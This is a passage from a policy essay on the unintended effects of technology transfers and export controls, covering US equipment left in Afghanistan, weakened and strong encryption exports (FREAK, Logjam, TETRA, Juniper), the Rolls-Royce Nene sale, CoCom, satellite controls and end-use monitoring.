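The Taliban took over the Afghan forces' equipment when the government collapsed in August 2021. The Pentagon estimated that $7.12 billion worth of US-funded weapons and equipment remained in the country. Ground vehicles accounted for $4.1 billion and aircraft for $923 million, according to Breaking Defense's *In Afghanistan $7.1B in planes, trucks, weapons seized by Taliban since withdrawal* (2022). Some politicians have valued the captured weapons at almost $85 billion, but that is the total the United States had spent on security assistance to Afghan forces since 2005, of which only $18.6 billion bought weapons and equipment. A Pentagon spokesman told Fox News that the equipment left behind was the Afghan forces', and that American troops had removed or destroyed nearly all of their own.

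Much of it was worth less to the Taliban than the estimate suggests. The aircraft total covers 78 aircraft at Kabul airport that American forces had disabled before leaving, according to The Blaze, summarising a CNN report. The Pentagon did not know the condition of the more than 40,000 vehicles. Its inspector general expected the aircraft and vehicles to have a limited life because Afghan forces had depended on American contractors to maintain them, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Iran had faced a similar problem with its F-14s. But John Sopko, the special inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, said that a lot of the equipment had not been destroyed and that the Pentagon's system for tracking weapons was "horrible", according to George Washington University.

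More than 300,000 weapons also remained. The Pentagon valued them at about $511 million, only 7 percent of the total, but rifles and machine guns need far less maintenance than helicopters and are easier to smuggle. Most of what the Taliban inherited came too late to help them defeat the Afghan government, but it made them better armed against later opponents and gave them weapons to sell.

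## Cryptography: weakened exports and the release of strong encryption

The American rifles that Islamic State and the Taliban captured worked as well for them as for the soldiers the United States had armed. The United States tried to avoid this problem with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, by letting companies sell foreigners a weakened version. In the late 1990s it let them sell the full-strength version. Weak exports could expose the supplier's own side to eavesdropping, while strong exports could hide an adversary's messages from the supplier. The common claim that cryptography exports backfired conflates the two policies, despite their opposite risks.

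Until 1996 the US government classed cryptographic tools as munitions and limited key lengths in exported products. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, reports that many companies sold weaker versions abroad or stayed out of foreign markets. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption because it gathered intelligence by intercepting foreign communications. It therefore had a clear rivalry motive, although the companies only wanted sales.

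### What a short key gives away

A key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for exported software in the early 1990s, has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. A 128-bit key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values. The same computer would need about 11 billion trillion years to try them all, and a million such computers would still need about 11,000 trillion years.

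Exported software also had a limit of 512 bits for public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. A 512-bit public key is far weaker than a 128-bit symmetric key, despite being longer, because public-key methods rely on a mathematical problem, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, that mathematicians know how to solve much faster than by trying every possibility.

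The people who set these limits expected that only the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, would have enough computing power to break the keys. That advantage was certain to shrink as computers got faster, but the weakened products remained in use.

### Export modes that outlived the rules

A web browser and a server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a form of encryption that both support. In the 1990s, the designers of the web's security protocols included weak "export-grade" options to comply with the American rules. The US government later dropped the rules, but many operators left the options on so that old software could still connect.

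On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could make the two use export-grade encryption, and then break it. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues had been testing how popular security software handled the protocol's many modes, work they described in *A Messy State of the Union*. Bugs in several major browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer, made them accept the weak mode even though they hadn't asked for it.

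Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to count the servers at risk. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade encryption, as did 26.3 percent of all secure web servers and 9.6 percent of secure sites at the million most popular domain names. The share later fell to 6.5 percent for servers with trusted certificates, but only to 8.5 percent for the popular sites.

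The weakness now affected Americans as well as foreigners. A week after the announcement, popular sites that still accepted the weak mode included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as well as those of the Chinese bank ICBC and Russian Railways. Researchers cracked an export-grade key that the NSA used for its own website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could then insert content into the site, but they had no access to the agency's network.

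Logjam followed later that year and affected Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. The server's digital signature did not cover its choice of encryption, so an attacker could pass off a weak reply as a normal one. Most of the long calculation needed to break the weak key depended on a single large prime number, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of preparation for that prime, they could recover the secret for an individual connection in about a minute. They found the flaw at 8.4 percent of secure sites among the million most popular domains (about 45,100 sites) and at 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates (about 489,000).

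These scans measured how many servers were exposed, not whether anyone had used the weakness to spy or steal. An attacker also needed a position on the network between the two computers. Some weak encryption would have remained in use even without export rules. Adrian and colleagues found that many servers used 1,024-bit primes, the usual choice at the time, and judged that a government could plausibly break those as well. But the export-grade options existed only because of the rules, and they were still putting American users at risk more than 15 years after Washington gave the rules up.

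### A weakened police radio

Export rules also weakened TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s. Police and armed forces in many countries use it, as do operators of pipelines, railways and power grids. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) disclosed its encryption methods only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. It reserved one method, TEA2, for European emergency services. Another, TEA1, was for general use worldwide, including by customers that could not get permission to buy stronger encryption.

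Researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the encryption methods from a Motorola radio. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), showed that one of these methods, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before using it. One graphics card tried every 32-bit key in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 460 million years.

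In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, said the group would have preferred a stronger key but could not have exported it. He would not call shortening the key a backdoor (a deliberate hidden way in). He also said he thought a 32-bit key had been strong enough 25 years earlier, but that is doubtful because Crypto Museum describes a demonstration that broke TEA1 on a 1998 laptop.

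The secrecy made the short key more dangerous. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that ETSI could have complied with export rules by openly using a 32-bit key. Buyers would then have known to add their own protection. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have advised their customers, but the manufacturers also had a commercial incentive not to, because they were selling the radios.

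At least one government knew about the weakness long before the public did. A leaked 2006 US diplomatic cable about American objections to an Italian sale of TETRA equipment to Iran described the encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). If Iran used such radios, the weakness would have helped anyone listening to them, which was the purpose of the export rules. But a power company in a friendly country could have bought the same cipher and been exposed in the same way.

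Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA. When Zetter replied that an intelligence agency would not announce one, he agreed. Harm is therefore possible but unrecorded, and the weakness will be slow to remove. Meijer and colleagues found no way to fix TEA1 that would keep new radios compatible with old ones, so moving a network to a better cipher means replacing or reprogramming every device.

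### Juniper's altered constant

The best evidence that an outsider took over a weakness of this kind comes from the case of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. The weakness was in Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had designed and an American standards agency had recommended. The case did not involve export rules.

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The Dual EC random number generator uses a published constant. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constant could have kept a related secret number and used it to predict all of the generator's later output from a small sample. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had designed the generator to allow this.

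In 2008, Juniper added Dual EC to the software of its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper used its own constant and later said that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, analyzed dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran because of a programming error. The same 2008 release lengthened a random value that the devices sent openly from 20 bytes to 32, which exceeded the roughly 26 bytes an eavesdropper needed.

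In 2012 unknown intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced the constant in its encryption with another, presumably one whose secret number they knew. They changed almost nothing else there. Juniper distributed the altered software to its customers, including the US government, for more than three years before disclosing the problem in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues checked that the method worked by buying a device, installing their own constant and decrypting their test connections.

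It is uncertain whether this was blowback from a government's decision. Nobody outside Juniper knows how the company chose its original constant, or whether anyone ever held the matching secret. Juniper's own engineers apparently made the 2008 changes, and the company has refused to explain them. If the NSA planted the weakness in Dual EC, the case meets the test of choice, and the intruders very probably benefited from the weakness. They could already alter Juniper's code, so they might have found another way to read the traffic. But building a new backdoor would have taken much larger changes, which Juniper would have been more likely to notice.

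### From the Clipper chip to free export

Until the 1970s, almost no one outside governments had strong cryptography. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography. By the end of the decade, US officials were discussing what to do about private use of strong encryption.

In 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. Manufacturers would build it into telephones to give the public strong encryption, and the government would store a copy of each chip's key so that police and intelligence agencies could listen in. Technology companies, privacy groups and politicians of both parties objected. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design, which ended a proposal already in trouble. Officials spent several more years promoting versions in which a certified third party would hold the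 keys, an arrangement called key escrow.

The export rules were also hard to apply to software. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for possible illegal export but closed the case in 1996 without charges. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a special licence. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code he had written as a graduate student. A federal judge held in 1996 that such code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

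Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a study. The resulting report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended that the government promote the wide use of cryptography. It described export controls as a conflict between the need to intercept foreign communications and the needs of American businesses to protect their information and sell their products. Tech Monitor reported that the 16-member committee opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow and wanted companies to be able to export products with 56-bit keys easily, with the limit rising over time. To make up for what the police would lose, the study proposed more research money and penalties for using encryption in a crime, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

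The proposal was cautious, because a well-funded agency with many computers could still have read the traffic. A single computer testing a billion keys a second would try every 56-bit key in a little over two years. The government eventually went further, and in 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. His administration at first offered to allow longer keys if companies kept copies of the keys for the authorities, then dropped that condition under pressure from industry and campaigners. In September 1999 it announced that it would remove virtually all limits on exporting retail encryption products, whatever the key length.

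The rivals that most influenced this decision were foreign software companies, and officials were not trying to strengthen allies against a hostile state, so the decision fits the definition of a rivalry motive only loosely. Kehl and colleagues found that industry groups warned of billions of dollars in lost sales, and that foreign-made encryption was already easy to find.

### What adversaries gained

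When the United States allowed exports of strong encryption in 1999, capable governments gained little because they could already get it. PGP had been circulating for eight years. In an essay for the Takshashila Institution, Goswami calls the controls a "Hollow Threat" because cryptography is just mathematics that any competent programmer can implement.

Goswami's argument proves less than it seems to, because a programmer can write a working cipher from a textbook but building a secure product around it is much harder. Juniper specialised in network security, yet the main protection in its software never ran, and the laboratory that certified the software missed the error. Strong encryption also protects only those who use it. In 1995, a foreign ministry worried about the NSA would have looked for good software, but most criminals and many minor officials would have used whatever came with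 their computers. These users probably gained the most from liberalisation, because ordinary products then came with strong encryption.

A count of the wiretaps that encryption defeated would measure only part of the harm from strong encryption. It would leave out the loss of foreign intelligence, which the export rules mainly protected, and cases in which police did not seek a wiretap because they expected to hear nothing useful. Intelligence agencies do not publish what they could no longer read, so outsiders cannot compare the loss directly with the benefits.

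The NSA kept some of its access. Adrian and colleagues estimated that an agency able to break one widely used 1,024-bit prime could read connections to 66 percent of the servers running a common type of private network. Leaked documents show that the NSA decrypted traffic on such networks on a large scale, which is consistent with its having broken such a prime, though it may have used other methods. In its 2013 budget request, the agency sought increases of more than $100 million for each of two codebreaking programmes. Buying strong American encryption therefore did not necessarily keep an adversary's messages secret from the United States, though it made them more expensive to read.

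### What commerce and defenders gained

Kehl and colleagues credit strong encryption with making online banking, electronic medical records, tax filing and secure remote work possible. These services clearly needed encryption, but it is less certain how much the change in export rules contributed. Americans could already use strong encryption within the United States, though the old rules discouraged it indirectly, because a company that sold software worldwide had to maintain two versions or give everyone the weak one.

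James Lewis argues in an article for the policy institute CEPA that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, and that American firms then came to dominate internet software and services. Foreign makers of encryption, like those of satellites, advertised that their products were free of American export restrictions, which is good evidence that the rules reduced American sales. But the United States also had the largest technology companies and plenty of investment capital, so its firms would probably have done well in the 2000s even if the rules had lasted a few years longer.

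The gain for defenders is easier to see. Strong encryption protects banks, hospitals and government offices from foreign spies as well as criminals, and the United States had more online to protect than most of its adversaries. The servers that still accepted export-grade keys in 2015 show some of the risk of keeping the export limits. If Washington had kept them, many more products would have had only the weak mode, and their users could not have fixed the problem by switching it off.

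### The law-enforcement case

Police officials have never accepted that the matter was settled. In September 2014 Apple announced that it would encrypt iPhones by default, and Google soon said the same of Android. James Comey, the director of the FBI, objected that this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law". Officials said they were "going dark", meaning that they could intercept messages with a court's permission but could no longer read them. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the San Bernardino shooters, but eventually got into it with outside help. R Street Institute's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021) describes a June 2020 bill that could have compelled companies to break their own encryption for the government.

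The officials have a reasonable case. A judge can authorise the search of a house, but encryption can make a similar order for a phone useless, even in a murder investigation. Most of the officials want something different from the export rules of the 1990s. Export-grade keys were weak against everyone, whereas key escrow would keep the encryption strong and give an authorised holder a spare key. FREAK and Logjam are therefore good arguments against short keys but not, by themselves, against escrow.

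The Juniper case bears on escrow more directly, because Dual EC worked like an escrow system whether or not anyone intended it to. Computer scientists had long warned that someone might steal the keys held in escrow. The intruders did not need to, because they changed a constant in Dual EC so that a key of their own would work, and no test of the output could have revealed the change. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a guaranteed-access system should have to prove that an attacker could not subvert it in the same way.

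Governments had few ways to undo the effects of exporting weakened encryption or allowing the release of strong encryption. A company can stop selling a weak cipher, but its customers may keep using it for decades. Nobody can recall strong encryption code once it is public, and the same is true of an AI model's published weights.

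## Selling to the rival and refusing to sell

A state that sells directly to its rival knows who will gain, whereas American officials could not know who would end up using the encryption that companies sold abroad. Britain sold jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947, and American companies sold it machine tools and equipment for a truck factory in the 1970s. Western governments refused the Soviet Union many other goods through CoCom, the committee that coordinated their export controls from 1949 to 1994. Refusing also hurt exporters and alliances, but that harm attracted less attention than British-designed engines in enemy fighters.

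### British jet engines and the MiG-15

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy two Rolls-Royce jet engines, the Nene and the Derwent, and the right to manufacture them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow warned that a refusal could further damage relations and end Britain's hopes of buying Soviet timber it badly needed. Britain also had large war debts, and Clement Attlee's Labour government had offered its military aircraft to any country that could pay. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce was already working on more powerful engines and expected to stay well ahead of any customer.

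Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told Attlee that Soviet factories could be producing copies in only three to five years, according to Smithsonian magazine. "How mad we are!" he said in one discussion of the sale. He had good reason to worry, since Soviet engineers were already copying three American B-29 bombers that had made emergency landings in Siberia in 1944.

The government refused to sell the manufacturing rights, which it classified as secret. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for several months on security grounds, but gave way in the autumn after Soviet pressure, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (1953), the parliamentary record. It licensed 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more the following March, along with 30 Derwents (Hansard, 1948). It banned further exports in March 1948.

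John Freeman of the Ministry of Supply later said in Hansard (1948) that the Nene had come off the secret list in the normal way and that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy. When a member of Parliament asked whether Britain had exchanged the engines for Soviet grain, Harold Wilson, then the trade minister, replied in Hansard (1948) that they were not part of the December 1947 trade agreement and that the contracts dated from August 1946 and March 1947. Britain sold the engines for commercial and diplomatic reasons, not to gain ground on a rival as the United States was trying to do with Atoms for Peace, so the sale meets the test of rivalry only loosely.

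Soviet engineers soon produced drawings of the Derwent but struggled to replace its heat-resistant alloy, and the combustion chambers of their first copies cracked. The Nene gave them what they needed most, an engine for a new high-speed fighter, the MiG-15. By October 1949 the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons, and factories were mass-producing an almost exact copy of the Nene. That was less than three years after the first deliveries, slightly sooner than the early end of Bevin's forecast.

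The MiG-15 began fighting in Korea in November 1950. It outclassed every American fighter there until the F-86 arrived, and it shot down or damaged B-29 bombers whenever it got past their escorts. Hansard (1951) records a minister's report that captured parts confirmed its engines were copies of the Nene, some altered to give more thrust. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that year that the improved copies were superior to any American jet engine.

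In Hansard (1953), the Conservative minister of supply, Duncan Sandys, estimated that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years. His deputy, A. R. W. Low, said the lead had been about five years in 1946 and three years or less by 1949. Both men were attacking the previous Labour government and had reason to exaggerate the loss, while Labour members had reason to play it down. One Labour member said the Ministry of Supply's experts thought the Russians could not have learned anything new from the engines. George Wigg argued that the real secret was the manufacturing know-how, which the Soviets could not get by buying an engine.

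The captured copies are strong evidence that the Soviets learned something from the engines. The trouble with the alloy showed that a lack of know-how was a real obstacle, but it delayed skilled engineers much less than the British had assumed. Refusing to sell the manufacturing rights therefore protected little once the Soviets had the engines.

Wigg also suggested that without the Nene the Soviets might have made more progress with captured German designs. Low found no evidence that the Soviets had reduced their work on those designs. In May 1954 the Soviet Union displayed large jet bombers with its own engines, which appeared more powerful than Rolls-Royce's newer Avon. The United States had been pressing Britain not to export airliners with the Avon because it feared the Soviets would copy that engine too. An American negotiator had admitted that his country's aircraft industry wanted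 the restriction. The Soviet Union could develop good jet engines without British help, so the sale mainly saved it time.

Those two years mattered because the Korean War began during them. If refusing to sell had delayed the MiG-15 squadrons until late 1951, American and British airmen would have fought in Korea for about another year before meeting the version of the aircraft they actually faced. The Soviets might have sent a fighter with a weaker engine instead, but it would have been less dangerous to the bombers.

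### Ball-bearing grinders and missile accuracy

In 1972 the United States licensed the export of Centalign-B grinders, machines made by the Bryant company of Vermont that grind the tiny grooves in which the balls of a miniature bearing run. Missile-guidance gyroscopes can use such bearings. A rougher bearing causes more friction, which makes the gyroscope drift and the missile miss by more. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a polemic on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, reports that the Soviet Union eventually imported 164 of the machines and calls them critically important for making missile-guidance bearings.

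The United States had blocked a Soviet order for 45 such machines in 1961, after objections from the Pentagon and the Senate. By 1972 President Richard Nixon was pursuing détente, an easing of tension with Moscow, and his administration hoped trade would give the Soviets a reason to preserve it. Supporters of the sale also argued that the Soviets could already make precision bearings and could buy comparable machines elsewhere. But after eleven years without the American machines, the Soviet Union ordered more than three times as many. This suggests that it had not found enough equally good machines elsewhere, though it may have wanted many of the American ones for civilian bearings.

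In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom's record implies for current chip controls, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) say the grinding machines probably helped the Soviets improve missile guidance. The timing makes a large effect doubtful. The SS-18 and SS-19, the missiles whose accuracy most alarmed American officials, were in flight tests by 1973 and entered service from about 1975. Their designers must have settled the guidance systems' main features before the new machines could have produced many bearings. In 1985, American intelligence also concluded that it had overestimated the SS-19's accuracy, which leaves less improvement to attribute to the machines.

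The machines may still have made good bearings cheaper, more uniform or easier to mass-produce, and later versions of the missiles may have benefited. Nobody has published evidence of where the Soviets installed all 164 machines or which bearings went into which gyroscopes. Refusing to sell the machines might therefore have delayed some missile improvements by a few years, or it might have held back only Soviet civilian industry.

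### The Kama River trucks

The Kama River plant, east of Moscow, was designed to make 150,000 heavy trucks a year. The Soviet government wanted Western companies to help build it and approached Ford in 1970. Melvin Laird, the US defense secretary, objected that the Soviet Union was shipping trucks to North Vietnam, which was then at war with the United States, and Ford withdrew. But the Nixon administration wanted better relations with Moscow, and other American companies wanted the orders. The following year the administration began licensing them to supply the plant, including one that designed its foundry.

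The first trucks left the factory in 1976. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, members of Congress were outraged to learn that some of the invading units were using the trucks. Lind and Mastanduno note that Washington had treated the factory's equipment as nonstrategic.

The trucks were useful to the Soviet army, but the invasion did not depend on them. Soviet factories had been making military trucks for decades, and the army had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 without any from the Kama plant. After Ford withdrew from the project, the Soviets took charge of it, divided the work among many suppliers, including French and West German firms, and were producing trucks six years later. This suggests that a complete American refusal would have raised the factory's cost and delayed it somewhat. To keep heavy trucks from the Soviet army, Washington would have needed Western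 Europe to refuse as well, and even then the army could have taken more trucks from civilian users.

The Soviet Union could learn more from some of these three sales than from others. Thane Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that the Soviet Union gained most from foreign technology in fields where its own engineers were already skilled, notably the military ones. Soviet aircraft designers had a fighter ready for a better engine, so they could use the Nene at once. Buying a modern truck factory did much less to help Soviet industry design the next one.

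### What CoCom achieved

CoCom was an informal agreement with no treaty because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Its members, including the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to withhold. Most wanted short lists of goods with clear military uses, but the United States kept trying to add more goods.

One reason was a change in what American officials thought needed protection. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel argued in the Bucy report that knowing how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. Such knowledge is much harder to divide into civilian and military kinds. The panel even wanted to control widely used computers, because familiarity with them would increase the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology. Lind and Mastanduno also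 describe how presidents restricted trade to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident. Officials, they add, kept items on the lists for fear that Congress would blame them for removing any. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as The Economist pointed out, anybody could buy at a thousand places.

As the lists grew, governments made more exceptions to them. CoCom members granted thousands a year in the 1970s, including one for the Bryant grinders, and one country's exports encouraged another's. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones in breach of the rules. It then sold the Soviets its own, with computer controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers,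 which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. The submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale explains only part of the improvement.

The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand officers of the KGB, its main intelligence service, were collecting foreign technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had obtained came through their intelligence services, some of it gathered openly. Lind and Mastanduno rightly treat the scale of this effort as evidence that controls leaked, but it also suggests that the controls inconvenienced the Soviets, because a government does not need spies and front companies to obtain what it can order. Buying in secret costs more, and the buyer gets no training, repairs or spare parts from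 the maker.

The worst dispute with allies came after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, blamed the policy for layoffs and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. The sanctions barely affected the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno count the dispute against CoCom, but the sanctions went beyond anything its members had agreed to. The episode is better evidence of the harm from forcing a wider embargo on allies than from maintaining a narrow one with their consent.

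### The semiconductor gap

The Soviet Union was well behind the United States in electronics throughout this period, but it is hard to know how much export controls contributed. In a 1986 report, the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, even after the Soviets had narrowed the gap by importing Western technology. The CIA judged that controls were only "possibly" a factor and gave more weight to poor production and management, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025).

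Plenty of evidence supports the CIA's emphasis. Soviet managers were rewarded for meeting production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put the quota at risk. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that the overall technology gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. If controls had been the main cause, easier access should have narrowed the gap. This is a weak test, however, because Washington kept restrictions on the most sensitive goods, and American companies were quickly improving their own technology at the same time.

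Other analysts thought the controls had more effect. Maurice Mountain calculated in 1978 that they accounted for part of an American lead of about two to five years in electronics, though he ran the Pentagon's export control effort and so was assessing his own programme. The economist Philip Hanson, who had no such interest, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

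The Pentagon later used documents from a KGB source code-named Farewell to estimate what the Soviets had gained by evading controls. It calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The later figure is about half the gap the CIA reported in 1986. The two agencies may have measured different things, since a generally backward industry can still produce a few good chips for the military. The Pentagon also wanted stricter enforcement, which a large estimate of the damage would support.

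If the Pentagon was even roughly right, Western technology helped the Soviets considerably in this field, and a better-enforced embargo would have delayed them by years. The Soviets would have stayed behind with or without an embargo if the CIA was right about management. The two agencies could both be partly right, because bad management could have kept most factories from using imported equipment well while a few military plants, with the best engineers and first claim on supplies, used it successfully. CoCom most needed to keep equipment out of those military plants.

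The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, reported in 1979 that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much. Later evidence has not settled the question. Export controls very probably made Soviet weapons more expensive and delayed some of them, but nobody has isolated their effect well enough to estimate reliably how many years of delay they caused.

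### American satellites on the munitions list

From the late 1980s the United States allowed Chinese rockets to launch American-built commercial satellites. Satellite owners got cheap launches, and dozens of American experts were able to observe Chinese rockets and launches, which CEPA counts as an intelligence gain. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral crashed just after lift-off. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, took part in a review of the accident, and the findings reached China without a State Department licence.

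Space rockets and long-range missiles use similar guidance and structures, so Congress feared that the advice had made Chinese missiles more reliable. In 1998 it passed a law moving commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list. The change took effect in March 1999. Selling a communications satellite to a company in a NATO country, or a minor part to a European satellite maker, then required the same kind of permission as selling a weapon.

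European governments subsidised their own component makers to replace American parts. The American rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but the French company Alcatel built satellites without any parts the rules covered, and in 2005 a Long March rocket launched one for a Hong Kong operator. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, a decline that Lind and Mastanduno attribute to the restrictions.

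The restrictions probably caused part of this loss, but other things changed in the same years. In 1998 American companies were building large fleets of satellites for two telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, which made their share unusually high. Iridium filed for bankruptcy in 1999 and Globalstar in 2002, and the wider collapse of telecommunications companies after 2000 reduced orders. European manufacturers were also merging into larger firms and might have won more business regardless of export rules. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in most years, so a handful of contracts can change a country's share by several points. A better test would compare orders from foreign and American operators, since only the foreign operators had to wait for American licences.

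By 2012 the US government had concluded that the listing was too broad. The Defense and State Departments reported to Congress that most communications satellites and their parts could return to the Commerce list without harming national security, since much of the technology was already common abroad. Smaller American suppliers had left the business, including some that had also served military programmes. In January 2013 Congress restored the president's power to move the items, and the administration moved most of them in 2014. Satellites with sensitive military or intelligence uses remained on the munitions list, and the ban on exports to China stayed in force.

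CEPA similarly blames the tighter controls that followed the Toshiba affair for driving American machine tool manufacturers out of business. Japanese companies had been taking their customers since the 1970s with cheaper and more reliable computer-controlled machines, so the export rules were at most one cause. In both industries, critics of controls tend to blame them for the whole decline, much as critics of the Kama and Bryant sales attributed Soviet military progress to American exports.

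### Comparing a sale with a refusal

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed judging export controls by whether they weaken another country's military enough to justify the harm they cause, including any loss of military strength to the country that imposes them. By the same reasoning, a sale's benefits to the supplier should outweigh the strength it gives the rival.

A fair comparison of selling and refusing has to measure each against what the rival would have had otherwise. The harm from the Nene sale is the time it saved the Soviet Union, not the whole military value of the MiG-15. Likewise, the benefit of a refusal is only the delay that remains after the rival has smuggled the goods, bought them elsewhere or developed its own. The comparison must also include what the supplier gained or lost. A sale may bring in money, timber or a chance to inspect the rival's rockets. A refusal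 may lose customers, close factories that the supplier's own armed forces need, strain alliances, and give foreign competitors a reason to develop replacements that they later sell to the rival.

A rival may catch up within a few years of a refusal, while an industry that has lost its customers may never recover. The supplier must also decide without knowing whether a war will make even a short delay valuable. When Britain licensed the first Nenes in September 1946, the Korean War was almost four years away.

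## How suppliers tried to keep control after the transfer

Once Britain had delivered its jet engines, it could not stop Soviet engineers from copying them. Other suppliers have tried to keep some control by inspecting what they sold, rationing spare parts or fuel, exporting weaker versions, or retaining the ability to switch off a service. Inspectors can only report misuse, while a supplier that controls parts or a service can also punish it by withholding them, but only if the buyer cannot get them elsewhere.

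### End-use promises and inspections

A foreign government that buys American weapons promises to use them for agreed purposes and not to pass them on without permission. End-use monitoring checks after delivery whether it has kept these promises. GAO's *Afghanistan Security* (2009) describes two levels of monitoring. For ordinary equipment held by a trusted partner, American officials note what they happen to see during visits, meetings and ceremonies. For sensitive items, they must regularly count the stock and check serial numbers against delivery records.

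The stricter rules have applied to Stinger missiles since the United States began selling them abroad in 1982. A buyer must let American officials inspect its missiles, and if it refuses, it risks being unable to buy more. These rules never covered the missiles that the CIA later tried to buy back from Afghan commanders.

The system worked poorly even for friendly governments. When the GAO reviewed it in 2004, the Pentagon did not know how many Stingers it had sold. The Army had recorded 7,551, while the agency that manages foreign arms sales had recorded 8,331. The GAO visited three of the American offices that inspected the missiles. Officials at one opened the cases they checked, those at another opened about a tenth of them, and those at the third read only the numbers on the outside, so they would not have noticed an empty case. Some offices had lost the delivery records and relied on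 the buyer's own list of serial numbers, so a government could have sold a missile and left it off the list.

None of this showed that a Stinger had been lost or diverted. In one country, inspectors found about 30 percent more missiles in the buyer's depots than the Army had on record, so that discrepancy was not evidence that the buyer had sold any.

### Why missing records are not proof of diversion

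In 2009 the GAO reported that the Pentagon lacked complete records for about 87,000 of the 242,000 weapons it had bought and shipped to Afghan forces since December 2004. The Pentagon could not supply serial numbers for about 46,000 of them, because the Army had not required its contractors to submit them. It had serial numbers for an estimated 41,000 more but no record of where those weapons were. The GAO projected the 41,000 figure from a random sample, with a margin of error of 10,000 either way.

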